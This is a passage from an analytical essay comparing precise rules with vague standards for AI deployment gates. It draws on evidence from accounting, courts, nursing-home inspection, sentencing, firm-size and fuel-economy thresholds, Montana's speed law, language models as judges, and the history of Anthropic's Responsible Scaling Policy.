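Accountants have the same debate about rules and standards, though they call them "rules-based" and "principles-based" approaches. Suppose a precise accounting standard requires a company to record a lease as debt if it lasts for at least 75% of a machine's working life. A company that wants to show less debt can sign a lease for 74%. Under a vaguer standard, the company would have to record the lease as debt if the deal amounted to buying the machine on credit, so a 74% lease might still count.

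Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis (2011), in *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards*, studied how reporting decisions depend on the precision of the standard and the strength of a company's audit committee, the directors who oversee its accounts. According to a later paper, *Standard precision and aggressive financial reporting*, people who prepare financial statements were more inclined to report aggressively under the more precise standard. The later paper notes that one would expect the reverse, because precise rules leave managers less room for judgment. It also cites older evidence that managers use such rules to structure transactions in their own interest, regardless of economic substance.

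People at the traffic light behaved worse when the requirement was less clear, but the accountants behaved worse when it was clearer. This is partly because the experiments counted different things. Molleman and colleagues counted people who broke the rule. An accountant who reports a 74% lease as something other than debt has obeyed a precise standard but defeated its purpose. This could not happen in the traffic-light experiment, where people could save time only by disobeying.

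The accountants also had more to fear, because those who stretch a vague standard may have to defend their reading to an auditor or a court, while nobody would ever question the online workers about moving on yellow. If that is what restrained the accountants, a vague criterion such as "acceptably low" will restrain makers at a gate only when they expect the reviewer to look closely, and not when a busy reviewer approves nearly everything.

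The accounting result does not show that precise standards produce worse accounts overall. Bright lines make companies' reports easier to compare, and investors may gain more from that than they lose from a few leases structured to get around the lines. A gate's author might accept some gaming near a written limit for a similar reason.

### Judges who do not follow the rule

A written limit is useful only if reviewers apply it. In *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 US federal judges realistic papers for a car accident case and 50 minutes to decide it. They had to choose which place's law governed the accident. Some judges worked under an old rule that picks the place where the wrong occurred, and others under the modern American standard, which picks the place with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The experimenters also varied which result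 the law supported and which side deserved more sympathy.

They found at best weak evidence that the law influenced the judges at all, or that the rule constrained them more than the standard did. They found no sign that sympathy mattered. They wrote on the website Conflict of Laws that the rule may constrain judges more, but that decisions were less predictable than they had expected even when the rule seemed clear.

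The experiment is too small to show whether rules constrain judges more than standards do. That comparison involves four groups of about 15 judges each, which leaves a margin of error of up to 50 percentage points either way, so the experiment could easily have missed a large advantage for rules. Its results may also apply less to deployment gates if counting an agent's harmful actions is easier than deciding which place's law governs an accident. Still, the judges' behaviour gives a gate's author reason to test whether reviewers agree on how to apply a written rule before relying on it, perhaps with the sample cases that Diver proposed.

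### Language models as judges

AI reviewers might follow written rules more faithfully than human reviewers, and they would reduce the application cost *e*. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) repeated an experiment originally run on 31 federal judges, using OpenAI's GPT-4o in place of the judges. The case was an appeal by a war criminal, and the case materials varied in how sympathetically they portrayed the defendant and in whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not, while the human judges had given some weight to sympathy.

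The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports on Eric Posner's April 2026 lecture about this work. In a choice-of-law experiment, AI models applied the rules with complete consistency and made no mistakes, while human judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong. Posner suggested that the models' consistency might also be a weakness. Law students tend to apply the law just as rigidly, and he asked whether anyone would want them as judges.

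Rigidity is more of a drawback under a standard than under a rule. A reviewer who departs from a rule's text has usually made an error, but whoever wrote a standard may have wanted the reviewer to depart from the expected answer. In *JusticeAxis*, Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure both excessive rigidity and unsupported departures. They collected 256 real criminal cases from 18 countries, and lawyers wrote three judgments for each: the court's own, a rigid one that applies the statute regardless of circumstances, and an ungrounded one that relies on arguments without legal support. They tested models on 128 of the cases and recorded which of the three judgments each model's outcome most resembled.

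| Model | Closest to the court's judgment | Closest to the rigid one | Closest to the ungrounded one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 93.8% | 5.5% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 90.6% | 5.5% | 3.9% |
| Grok 4.6 | 89.8% | 7.8% | 2.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.4% | 11.7% | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 66.4% | 11.7% | 21.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 54.7% | 14.8% | 30.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34.4% | 20.3% | 45.3% |

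The top four models are commercial, and their judgments were usually the closest to the court's decisions. Their errors were more often rigid than ungrounded, though the numbers are small (7 of 8 errors were rigid for GPT-5.6 and 7 of 12 for Gemini). The other three are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and they made more errors of both kinds, but mostly ungrounded ones. A company that picks a cheap model as its reviewer might therefore get poorly grounded judgments rather than overly strict ones.

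Tu and colleagues also built a system around Qwen that establishes the facts one legal element at a time and consults lessons from other cases. It raised the share of Qwen's judgments that were closest to the court's from 54.7% to 85.2%. Without the lessons on how circumstances had affected past decisions, the system's errors shifted towards the rigid judgment. An AI reviewer at a gate would probably need a similar file of past decisions, which would not yet exist when it reviewed the first few applicants.

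These tests are easier than applying a deployment gate in one respect, because each case came with candidate statutes and comparable precedents, while a standard such as "acceptably low risk" comes with no statute. The cases were also public and already decided, so some models may have been trained on them.

A model can respond to more than a rule's wording. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) considers cases like a ban on shoes meant to keep an apartment's floor clean. A visitor in brand-new shoes violates the text of the ban but not its purpose, and people give weight to both when they judge such cases. The paper argues that language models also grasp this concept of a rule. However, repeated answers from one model varied less than the answers of a comparable group of people. Running one model five times may therefore not reveal a close call that would split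 five human reviewers three to two, and all five runs may make the same mistake.

A model can also be unstable even when its runs agree. Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges* describes an experiment in which an irrelevant remark, such as "Red is the best color in the world", influenced a model's answer to a question about tomatoes. The same commercial model might answer an identical question differently a few months later. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), models took the exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears procurement disputes. The most advanced, including GPT-4.1, wrote decisions that could look professional to non-experts but contained serious flaws. The models' rulings sometimes cited provisions that do not exist. When another model graded the answers, its marks differed substantially from the human examiners' marks. Newer models may do better, but a gate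 reviewer has a similar job when it reads a polished safety case.

### What a cheap reviewer does to the break-even point

In the running example, the rule breaks even at 10 requests. If an AI reviewer cut the extra review cost from $40,000 to $4,000, the rule would break even at 25. If makers could also test their designs on the same model, cutting their prediction cost from $20,000 to $2,000, it would break even at 100, which would take more than eight years at 12 requests a year.

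These savings depend on the quality of the decisions. If the AI reviewer's mistakes cost clients $20,000 more per request than those of a fixed limit, and makers still had to spend $20,000 on predictions, the break-even point would fall back from 25 requests to 14. Frequent changes to the model would have a similar effect, because a maker who tested a design in January might face a different reviewer in June.

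The gate's operator could prevent this by keeping one version of the model for a year. But makers with access to that version could submit hundreds of drafts and learn which wording wins approval. They would have found an unwritten fixed line, which they could game like any other. One remedy is to let makers consult the model about their designs but have a person, or a different model, decide the actual request. That makes predictions less reliable and adds back some of the work of review.

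### From participants to companies

The accountants are probably the best guide to how a maker would behave near a written limit, because they make professional decisions on a company's behalf that outsiders will check. The online workers are a weaker guide because they could gain only 15 pence by moving on yellow, whereas the coding agent's maker would gain $5 million by passing the gate. The larger sum makes bending the rule more tempting, but the maker also has lawyers and will need the same reviewer's approval again.

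Companies also make such decisions in groups, while these experiments mostly studied individuals. A cautious lawyer might correct an engineer's self-serving reading of "harmful action", or everyone in the meeting might share it because they would all profit from the release.

Participants in most of the experiments made only one decision, which makes a standard look vaguer than it would be at a gate that handles many requests. By the fifth request, a maker has seen four decisions and knows something about what the reviewer wants. The effects of vagueness should therefore be strongest for newcomers and for unfamiliar kinds of agent.

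Compliance rates can also mislead about safety. Suppose that under a vague criterion every maker honestly builds an agent that takes 4 harmful actions in 10,000 tasks. Under a written limit, two-thirds of makers cut the rate to 2, and the other third cheat in the trial with agents that take 5. Cheating has increased, but the average has fallen from 4 harmful actions per 10,000 tasks to 3.

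## Field studies of rules and standards in law and regulation

Inspectors, judges and carmakers work under rules and standards for years and have much more to lose than people in an experiment, so their records are a harder test of the theory. But legislatures don't assign rules at random, so what looks like the effect of a rule may be due to something else about the country or period.

### Nursing homes in Australia and the United States

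In 1987 Australia introduced 31 broad standards for nursing homes. Homes had to provide a homelike environment, for example, and staff had to respect residents' dignity. Governments, the industry, unions and consumer groups had all agreed to the wording, but critics dismissed it as "motherhood statements". The United States, by contrast, had more than 500 federal requirements by 1986, and because states added their own, most American inspectors were checking over a thousand.

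Braithwaite and Braithwaite (1995), in *The Politics of Legalism*, compared how often inspectors in each country reached the same verdict. At first they shared the critics' doubts that two people could give something like dignity the same rating. To test this, they sent an experienced nurse into each of 50 Australian homes at the same time as the official team of two or three inspectors. The nurse and the team could not discuss the home until both had rated every standard as met, requiring action or requiring urgent action. They then compared their ratings.

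The raters agreed far more than expected. Their independent ratings of the homelike environment matched in 88% of homes, and in 94% after they had talked. When the researchers added each home's ratings into a total score, the reliability coefficient was 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement.

In the Australian study, homes met 12 of the 31 standards less than half the time, and the nurse and the team agreed about failures as often as about passes. High pass rates therefore don't explain their agreement, though they can make inspectors agree often by chance. For example, two inspectors who each pass 90% of homes at random will both pass the same home 81% of the time.

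For the United States, Braithwaite and Braithwaite relied on three earlier studies in which two teams inspected the same homes.

| Where | Homes | Time between inspections | Violations that both teams cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin | 20 | About a month | 8% of those that either team cited |
| New York and Massachusetts | 13 | None | 58% of those that either team cited |
| Tennessee | 21 | One day | 25% of those that the first team cited |

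Repairs between the visits can't explain the low figures. In Tennessee the second team found twice as many violations as the first. In Wisconsin the state's inspectors cited 3 of the more serious violations, and the federal team that came later cited 28.

However, the American percentages are not comparable with the Australian ones. Suppose two teams each cite 20 of 500 requirements, and 5 of their citations match. Only 14% of the requirements cited by either team were cited by both, but the teams agree on 470 of the 500 requirements, or 94%. The studies therefore exaggerate the contrast between the countries, although the large differences in how many violations each team found suggest real disagreement. Braithwaite and Braithwaite acknowledge that their hypothesis may be false, since all the studies were small and had design flaws. They also accept that a list of 500 requirements offers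 499 wrong places to record a problem. They consider this a flaw of the long list, because inconsistent ratings harm a home whatever their cause.

Some of the most useful evidence comes from Wisconsin, where researchers had five pairs of professionals rate nine homes on 11 general criteria. The pairs agreed fairly well, with a reliability of 0.78, so American professionals could evidently agree about a home when they had a short list. In a later sample of 65 homes, however, these simple ratings had almost no relation to the number of violations that official inspectors had cited.

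### What inspectors did with the long list

Braithwaite and Braithwaite also watched 103 inspections in the two countries. American inspectors could not check hundreds of requirements, so they formed a general view of the home, looked for regulations that fitted the problems they had noticed, and ticked "met" for everything else. One team passed a home on every dietary requirement because the food problems were too serious to investigate in the time available. Two weeks later, a dietician failed the home on many of them.

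The long list also gave inspectors more discretion over how harsh to be, although lawmakers had added the detail to limit discretion. Inspectors could record a problem under a requirement the home had violated before, making it a repeat violation, or under one with no real consequences.

In Australia, each inspection team met after the visit and listed good and bad points under each of the 31 standards. It then had to justify its ratings to the home's managers. The managers knew what the standards meant in practice, because 93% of the directors of nursing had taken a course on them. When 410 directors rated their own homes, they agreed with the inspectors 92% of the time on average. This is the kind of shared understanding that Diver said could make a vague phrase as transparent as an age limit.

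Prescribed procedures also made gaming easier. If inspectors counted how many residents attended activities, managers could wheel in sleeping residents to raise the count. One administrator told the researchers, "Give us the rules and we'll play the game." Some inspectors also bent the rules, but they did it to help residents. Until 1990 they had to examine a random sample of residents, and they sometimes slipped in one who had complained of mistreatment. In Chicago, an inspector ignored a ban on men and women in adjoining rooms sharing a toilet, because neither resident could use it and moving either would have upset them. He warned the managers that a colleague might cite them for it.

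Agreement between inspectors does not show that they were right. The Australian teams checked how a home looked after residents' money by asking about it and reading the home's documents, so two teams would agree even if both missed a fraud that a full audit would reveal. American inspectors watched staff give out medicines and often found error rates of 10% or more. The Australian visits consistently missed such errors. The 50 homes were also in two states, New South Wales and Victoria, and Braithwaite and Braithwaite suspected that inspectors from different states would agree much less.

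The study is hard to apply to deployment gates mainly because the two systems differed in the number of criteria as well as their form. At ten minutes each, 31 criteria take about five hours to check and 500 take more than 80. The average Australian inspection lasted six and a half hours. The study therefore applies more to gates with long checklists than to the coding agent's single limit of 2 harmful actions, which a reviewer can't swap for another rule.

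### Judges after the guidelines became advisory

Studies of criminal sentencing mostly find the opposite. In the 1970s, US federal judges could choose almost any sentence up to the legal maximum, and a 1974 study found that a defendant who received three years from one judge would have received twenty from another. Congress responded in 1984 by creating a commission to write sentencing guidelines. The guidelines set a range based on the seriousness of the crime and the defendant's criminal record, and judges had to stay within it unless they could justify a departure.

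Three Supreme Court decisions turned the federal sentencing guidelines from something close to a rule into a weak presumption. In 2005 the Court held in *United States v. Booker* that binding guidelines violated the right to a jury trial, and made them advisory. Two decisions in 2007, *Gall* and *Kimbrough*, made it harder for appeal courts to overturn sentences outside the range and let judges depart from it because they disagreed with the commission's policy.

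Researchers can measure a judge's effect on sentence length because many courthouses assign cases to judges at random. Over hundreds of cases, every judge in a courthouse should see roughly the same mix of crimes and defendants. If one judge still gives longer sentences on average, the difference probably comes from the judge rather than the cases.

Yang (2013), in *Have Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?*, cites two studies of how sentences differed between judges before and after sentencing guidelines were introduced. Anderson, Kling and Stith estimated that, in 25 cities, the expected difference between two judges' sentences fell from 17% to 11% of the sentence, or from 4.9 months to 3.9. The fall in months is proportionally smaller because sentences became longer. Hofer and colleagues found that the judge's identity explained 2.32% of the variation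 in sentences before the guidelines and 1.24% after.

Yang then studied the opposite change, using data on more than 600,000 defendants sentenced between 2000 and 2009. The version published in 2014 covers almost 400,000. Before *Booker*, a judge one standard deviation harsher than average (harsher than about five in six colleagues) gave sentences 2.6 months longer than the average judge did. After the 2007 decisions, the difference was 5.3 months. If judges' severity follows a bell curve, two judges picked at random would have differed by about 3 months in the earlier period and 6 months in the later one.

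An earlier study by Scott of ten judges in Boston shows how such a gap can open. *Booker* gave every judge more freedom, but only some of them used it. Some continued to sentence below the range in about 16% of cases, as they had before the decision, while others began to do so in as many as 53%.

The main weakness of these studies is that they compare periods, and other things changed between 2000 and 2009, including the charges that prosecutors brought. Yang identifies mandatory minimum sentences as another prominent source of disparity. A mandatory minimum is about as strict as a rule can be, but the prosecutor decides whether to bring the charge that triggers it. Like the American inspectors, prosecutors could apply strict rules inconsistently by choosing among them. Comparing averages may also hide disparity, since a judge who is harsh on drug crimes and lenient on fraud can look typical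 overall.

Starr (2024), in *Did Booker Increase Disparity?*, calls the evidence that *Booker* increased disparity unpersuasive. The estimate that disparity doubled should therefore carry less weight than it did ten years ago, though separate studies found the earlier drop in disparity when the guidelines came in. Researchers also disagree about *Booker*'s effect on racial disparity. The Sentencing Commission found larger racial differences after the decision, others found no significant change in the length of sentences, and one pair of scholars attributed the recent increase mainly to mandatory minimums.

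More consistent sentences are not necessarily better. In a 2010 survey, 75% of federal district judges said that the advisory system best served the purposes of sentencing, and only 3% preferred the mandatory one. Judges naturally like having discretion, but they also see the defendants for whom the sentencing range is wrong.

### French firms with 49 employees

Economists have looked for gaming at fixed thresholds by studying who ends up just on the favourable side. The number of firms normally falls smoothly as size increases, so firms with 49 employees should be only slightly more common than firms with 50. If a law begins to apply at 50 employees, and there are far too many firms at 49 and too few just above, the law is probably keeping some firms below that size. Economists call this pattern bunching, and they can check whether the law explains it by looking at sizes where no law changes,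 where bunching should not appear.

In France, many labour laws start to apply when a firm has 50 employees, including the requirement to set up a works council to represent staff. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, studied the whole population of French firms from 1995 to 2007. The number of firms of each size shows that some stay below the threshold to avoid these laws, but estimating the cost of this avoidance requires a model of how large they would otherwise have become. In their model, more talented managers run larger firms. A manager who could profitably employ 55 people may stop at 49 if the extra output is worth less than the cost of complying.

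They estimated that the laws cost a firm above the line as much as a 2.3% tax on labour would. For a firm with annual wages of €2 million, that is €46,000 a year. The sum is modest, but the firm pays it every year it stays above 50 employees, so not hiring the employee who would take it over the line can be worth it.

The cost to the whole economy is much less certain. In an earlier version of the paper, Garicano and colleagues put the loss below 1% of national income if wages adjust freely, and above 5% if wages cannot fall. Workers lost the most in both cases, and small firms gained. Both estimates use the same firms and differ only because of the assumption about wages. The estimates also do not measure the value of works councils and the other protections to the employees who get them.

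A cluster of firms at 49 employees doesn't show how they got there. Some may have stayed small, while others may have hired temporary workers, split into two companies or miscounted their staff. A firm that really stays small has changed its conduct in response to the law and produces less as a result. One that splits in two has gamed the line in the sense used earlier, because it employs as many people as before.

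### Cars that just qualify

A similar pattern appears in American fuel-economy ratings. The Gas Guzzler Tax applies to cars rated below 22.5 miles per gallon and rises in steps as the rating falls. A maker pays $1,000 on a car rated at 22.4 and nothing on one rated at 22.5, a jump that economists call a notch. Fuel-economy labels create more notches because they round the rating to a whole number.

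Sallee and Slemrod (2012) found in *Car notches* that carmakers precisely manipulated their ratings at both the tax and the label notches so that cars just qualified for better treatment. Carmakers seem especially able to do this because they can test a design, adjust it slightly and retest it before it goes on sale.

The tax schedule shows why notches waste money. Raising a car from 22.4 to 22.5 miles per gallon saves about 2.4 gallons over 12,000 miles, roughly a year's driving. The maker saves $1,000 in tax and would spend up to that much on the change. Raising another car from 20.6 to 21.4 saves about 22 gallons, but both ratings fall within one step of the tax, so the maker saves nothing. The tax gives the maker a reason to improve the first car, even though improving the second would save about nine times as much fuel. A tax that rose gradually would reward both improvements in proportion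 to the fuel saved.

A maker might get a rating just above the line by fitting lighter parts, which really saves those 2.4 gallons, or by finding a favourable way to run the test, which saves none. Both would produce a cluster of ratings just above the line, so the data show clearly that makers aim at the line but much less clearly how often they game the measurement.

A gate's author would have trouble using this method because it needs a lot of data. Suppose 36 coding agents apply over three years, and about 5 would finish their trials with exactly 2 harmful actions if there were no gaming. If 9 did so, that would be weak evidence of gaming, because chance alone would produce 9 or more about 7% of the time. With so few applicants, a reviewer would learn more from the logs of each maker's trials than from a chart of the results.

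### Montana's speed law

Kaplow's example of a law against "excessive speed" has a close counterpart in Montana. A 1955 statute required motorists to drive no faster than was "reasonable and proper", considering traffic, brakes, the vehicle's weight, the road and the view ahead. After Congress repealed the federal speed limits in 1995, Montana had no numerical daytime limit, so only this standard restricted daytime speed on the open highway.

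In March 1996, a patrol officer followed Rudy Stanko for eight miles at a steady 85 miles per hour. The road was dry, traffic was very light, and Stanko's sports car was nearly new and in excellent condition. But the road was narrow and hilly, and frost had buckled it in places. The officer gave Stanko a ticket, and two juries in turn found him guilty.

On appeal, in *State of Montana v. Rudy Stanko* (1998), the Montana Supreme Court asked the state's attorney general what speed would have been reasonable. He could not give a number, or say what speed a driver could safely assume was legal in a new car on a clear, dry day. About 190 officers patrolled the roads with no guidelines on what speed was too fast, and the statute did not say how to weigh its factors. The court added that working out a safe speed from sight lines and stopping distances was a job for highway engineers, who put up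 signs. It struck down the speed provision by four votes to three as too vague for a criminal law, though the state could still prosecute reckless driving.

One dissenting judge pointed out that motorists had apparently understood the statute for 43 years. For about half that time, though, they also had a numerical federal speed limit to follow. Two other dissenters thought 85 mph was plainly too fast for that road, since Stanko could not have stopped for a farm vehicle just over a hill.

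The case is a single dispute, so it can't measure how often drivers misjudged the standard. Both juries reached the same verdict, which suggests that the people applying the standard may have agreed quite well about Stanko's driving. But their agreement didn't help a driver who had to choose a speed before any jury met. A gate could have the same problem if its reviewers always agreed with one another but never explained their decisions to makers.

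Numerical limits took effect in May 1999. The Associated Press' *Sky no longer the limit on Montanabahn* reported that support for them had grown after highway deaths increased. The state's traffic safety chief said people had been coming to Montana to see how fast their cars could go. Some drivers had evidently taken the lack of a number as permission, as Korobkin's account of self-serving bias would predict. But the increase in deaths is weak evidence against the standard, because deaths also vary with traffic, weather and chance.

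A later version of Montana's statute, the Montana Legislature's *Speed restrictions*, sets a daytime maximum of 70 miles per hour on many highways but still requires drivers to go no faster than is "reasonable and prudent" in the conditions. Driving at 70 in a snowstorm can therefore be illegal, but clear weather does not excuse driving at 85. An anti-abuse clause would likewise give the coding gate's reviewer discretion to be stricter than the rule but not more lenient.

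### When reviewers apply rules more consistently

The nursing-home study found more agreement under standards, while the early sentencing studies found more under rules. Part of the difference may be that precise rules don't produce consistent decisions when officials are free to choose whether to apply them. The sentencing guidelines made a judge calculate one range for each defendant, and an appeal court could check the calculation. The American nursing-home inspectors chose which of several hundred requirements to look at, and nobody checked the ones they had ticked without looking.

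Officials also applied the standards in different ways. An Australian team argued over each rating and then defended it to people who had taken a course on the standards, while a federal judge passes sentence alone. Agreement would probably have been lower if Australian inspectors had worked alone without comparing notes, and the sentencing gap might have been narrower if judges had decided in panels. None of these studies varied both the type of criterion (rule or standard) and the way officials worked, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

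A single limit on harmful actions will therefore probably produce more consistent decisions at the coding gate than one reviewer's sense of what is "acceptably low". A checklist of 500 precise items may well do worse than a few broad questions that a panel must discuss and answer in writing. The cost model also relies on a rule saving the reviewer work, which a long checklist may not do. If the checklist cost $10,000 more to apply than the standard, the saving in application cost, *e*, would be −$10,000 instead of $40,000. A rule that cost $600,000 to write would then break even at 60 requests, compared with 10 in the original example.

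The evidence on guidance is less divided. Bunching confirms that people plan around precise rules, as Kaplow's model assumes, because firms and carmakers can stop just short of a threshold only if they know where it is. The same precision makes both guidance and gaming possible. A French firm can plan to stay at 49 employees, and a carmaker can aim for 22.5 miles per gallon, but a driver in Montana who wanted to go as fast as the law allowed had no specific speed to aim for.

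Before choosing between a rule and a standard, a gate's author could combine Diver's sample cases with the Australian method by having two reviewers read the same 10 files and record their decisions before speaking to each other. If each review under the standard takes an extra $40,000 of work, the illustrative figure used here, a second reading of all 10 would cost about $400,000, so a company might start with three or four. If the reviewers disagreed about those, the company would learn, without paying for the rest, that makers could not predict the decisions either.

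## How AI companies' own gates moved between fixed thresholds and judgment

AI companies have run gates on their own models since 2023, and those models have changed far faster than nursing homes or courts do. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has the longest public record. In September 2023 it published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar plans, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis from the research centre GovAI. The testing organisation METR compared three early plans in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that all three set conditions for halting development and deployment if a company's safeguards were not good enough.

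The evidence from these plans amounts to a few case reports. The companies wrote most of the documents, and nobody can observe how the same company would have behaved under a different criterion.

### Anthropic's if-then policy

The first RSP committed Anthropic to having stricter safeguards in place if a model reached a stated level of ability, for example in the biology needed to make a weapon. Each set of safeguards was called an AI Safety Level, or ASL. Anthropic (2026) later explained that it had defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely blank, because it could not yet specify the right safeguards for models several generations away. If models advanced faster than the safeguards, the company would "commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models", a promise that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz later cited against it in *Anthropic Responsible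 Scaling Policy v3*. The policy was close to a rule for models near ASL-3, but for models near ASL-4 it was a promise to write a rule before one was needed.

Some of the procedural requirements were exact enough for anyone to check. Anthropic admitted in October 2024, in its public log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026), that it had finished a round of tests 3 days after its three-month deadline. It had also left out some basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do, and had not designed one set of tests to establish the sixfold margin for further scaling mentioned in the policy. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed testing, and concluded that the policy needed more flexibility.

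The deadline may have been over-inclusive, since Anthropic says the 3 extra days made the tests better. But the company also doubled the limit after overrunning it. Outsiders can argue about this only because the deadline was a number. Anthropic would have had no overrun to admit if its duty had been to test "often enough".

On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, and it put ASL-3 safeguards into effect the same month. The cost model predicts amendments like this, because a company can rewrite its own limit when compliance becomes expensive. Anthropic called the revision minor, however, and its staff had never agreed on what the old wording required. According to Holden Karnofsky, who later led the policy's overhaul, some thought the company had to stop even technical employees with authorised access from stealing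 a model, while others thought the standard required much less.

### A threshold nobody could measure

Anthropic activated ASL-3 as a precaution because it could no longer show that the risk was low, although it had not shown that any model was dangerous. Its models had begun to pass most of the biology tests it could run quickly, but passing a quick test does not prove that a model would help someone build a weapon. Anthropic called this gap a "zone of ambiguity". To narrow it, the company supported a large trial in a wet lab, where people handle real biological materials. The results were ambiguous too, and Anthropic noted that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. In February 2026, nine months after the safeguards took effect, Karnofsky described the trial's results as still forthcoming.

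The delay makes reassuring results less useful than alarming ones. If a trial found that an older model gave novices a lot of help, a stronger model would very probably do the same, but a finding of little help might not apply to the next model at all. So slow studies can show that a safeguard is necessary, but they can seldom show in time that it is unnecessary.

The threshold for automating AI research had a similar problem. Under a definition Anthropic adopted in March 2025, a model crossed the first threshold if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". In February 2026, Anthropic decided that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed this threshold, but admitted that ruling it out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later it dropped the definition, just under 11 months after adopting it.

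The definition was fixed, but Anthropic had no reliable way to measure whether a model met it. Its staff had to judge whether a model had crossed the threshold, so in practice the threshold worked as a standard. A criterion can stop being useful in this way when the tests behind it no longer work, even if its wording still describes exactly what its author cares about.

### What version 3.0 changed

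Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on February 24, 2026, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Under the recommendations, a developer whose model reaches a threshold "should make a strong argument" that the model will not make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. Anthropic hopes to follow these recommendations but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

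Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards, including ASL-3. But it dropped its commitment to pause and moved protection against theft by states from its commitments to its recommendations. In return, it promised to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, with safety goals it will grade itself on, and a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining how dangerous its models are and why it is going ahead. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by arguing that it adds little to the risk competitors already create, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the report.

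"Strong argument" is a standard, and it essentially calls for a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that the method comes from safety-critical industries. Because the developer chooses the evidence, a requirement for a safety case can remain usable when every model passes last year's tests. But competent reviewers may disagree about the same argument. Anthropic conceded that different parties may have very different ideas of good risk assessment.

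The company soon began making the new policy more specific. The table compares the last wording before the overhaul with version 3.0 and with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8.

| Subject | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated AI research | A model can do an entry-level researcher's whole job (a second, higher line covered dramatic acceleration) | A model can compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Models can replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation |
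| New biological or chemical weapons | A model substantially helps moderately resourced state programmes | A model significantly helps, for example, expert-backed teams to cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19 | A model lets a well-funded team do without the world-leading specialist it would otherwise have to recruit |
| Inadequate safeguards | Pause, unless a rival passes the threshold without equivalent safeguards | Explain any decision to go ahead in a Risk Report | The same, with an explicit statement that Anthropic remains free to pause |

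Version 3.0's phrase about compressing two years of progress was ambiguous. It could mean that AI doubles the speed at which capabilities improve, or that it doubles researchers' productivity, which would speed up capabilities by less. Anthropic chose the first meaning five weeks later. Version 3.4 adds a worked example. If a year's progress normally equals a ninefold increase in effective computing power, doubling the rate means an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). It also defines a competitive cost as one within a factor of 5, and scarce specialists as a group that might number in the hundreds. Someone must still judge whether automation "plausibly" caused the faster progress.

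Anthropic revised the policy four times in the 29 months up to version 3.0, including that version, and four more times in the next four and a half months. Several of the later changes were small, but the pace suggests that Anthropic still needed definitions after it replaced fixed thresholds with an argument. *From Principles to Rules* recommended starting with principles and adding rules as practices matured. Anthropic started with thresholds, replaced them with a principle and then added detail again. The added detail did not make the policy stricter. A model now reaches the threshold when it can replace an entire research staff, which is much harder than the earlier test of doing one junior researcher's job.

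### Karnofsky's case for flexible goals

Karnofsky, who helped devise this kind of policy in 2023, considers version 3.0 an improvement in the climate of 2026, though he grants that the situation might be different if there were strong political will to slow AI down. He argues that a binding promise makes it harder to do the wrong thing later only if whoever wrote it foresaw the situation correctly. Otherwise it makes it harder to do the right thing, and promises about AI usually rely on forecasts about models that nobody has seen.

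Karnofsky also believes the old thresholds put pressure on Anthropic's assessments of its own models. A finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced the company to stop developing AI, possibly for years, until it could protect its models against the best-resourced states. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND that calls the highest level of this security "currently not possible". Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to conclude that models fell below the thresholds, though he does not think his colleagues made unreasonable decisions.

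The theory of gaming explains this pressure. To take invented figures, suppose the evidence about a model is ambiguous, and finding that it has crossed the threshold would cost the company $20 million in new filters. Staff can easily be frank. If the same finding would cost $10 billion in lost sales, they have 500 times as much reason to interpret the evidence hopefully. A severe consequence makes a threshold more protective only if the people who apply it can resist that temptation.

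In place of severe consequences, Karnofsky would rely on a public goal that leaders support and staff can reach, and on the embarrassment of missing it. He thinks these created most of the pressure on Anthropic to meet ASL-3. To do so, the company developed classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for help with weapons. Many departments had to cooperate to run them on live products, keep their costs down and deal with customers whose harmless requests they blocked. Karnofsky believes the company would not have done all this without something like the RSP.

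ASL-4 produced no such urgency, although the threat of a pause applied there too. Its goals were so far out of reach that staff could only try projects that were unlikely to succeed, or improve security gradually and hope the requirement would not apply soon. Karnofsky also worries that the focus on preventing the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, took effort from duller security work that would have helped against many kinds of attack. He therefore prefers goals that are ambitious but achievable, and the company can change if it finds a better use for the effort.

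### What the critics answer

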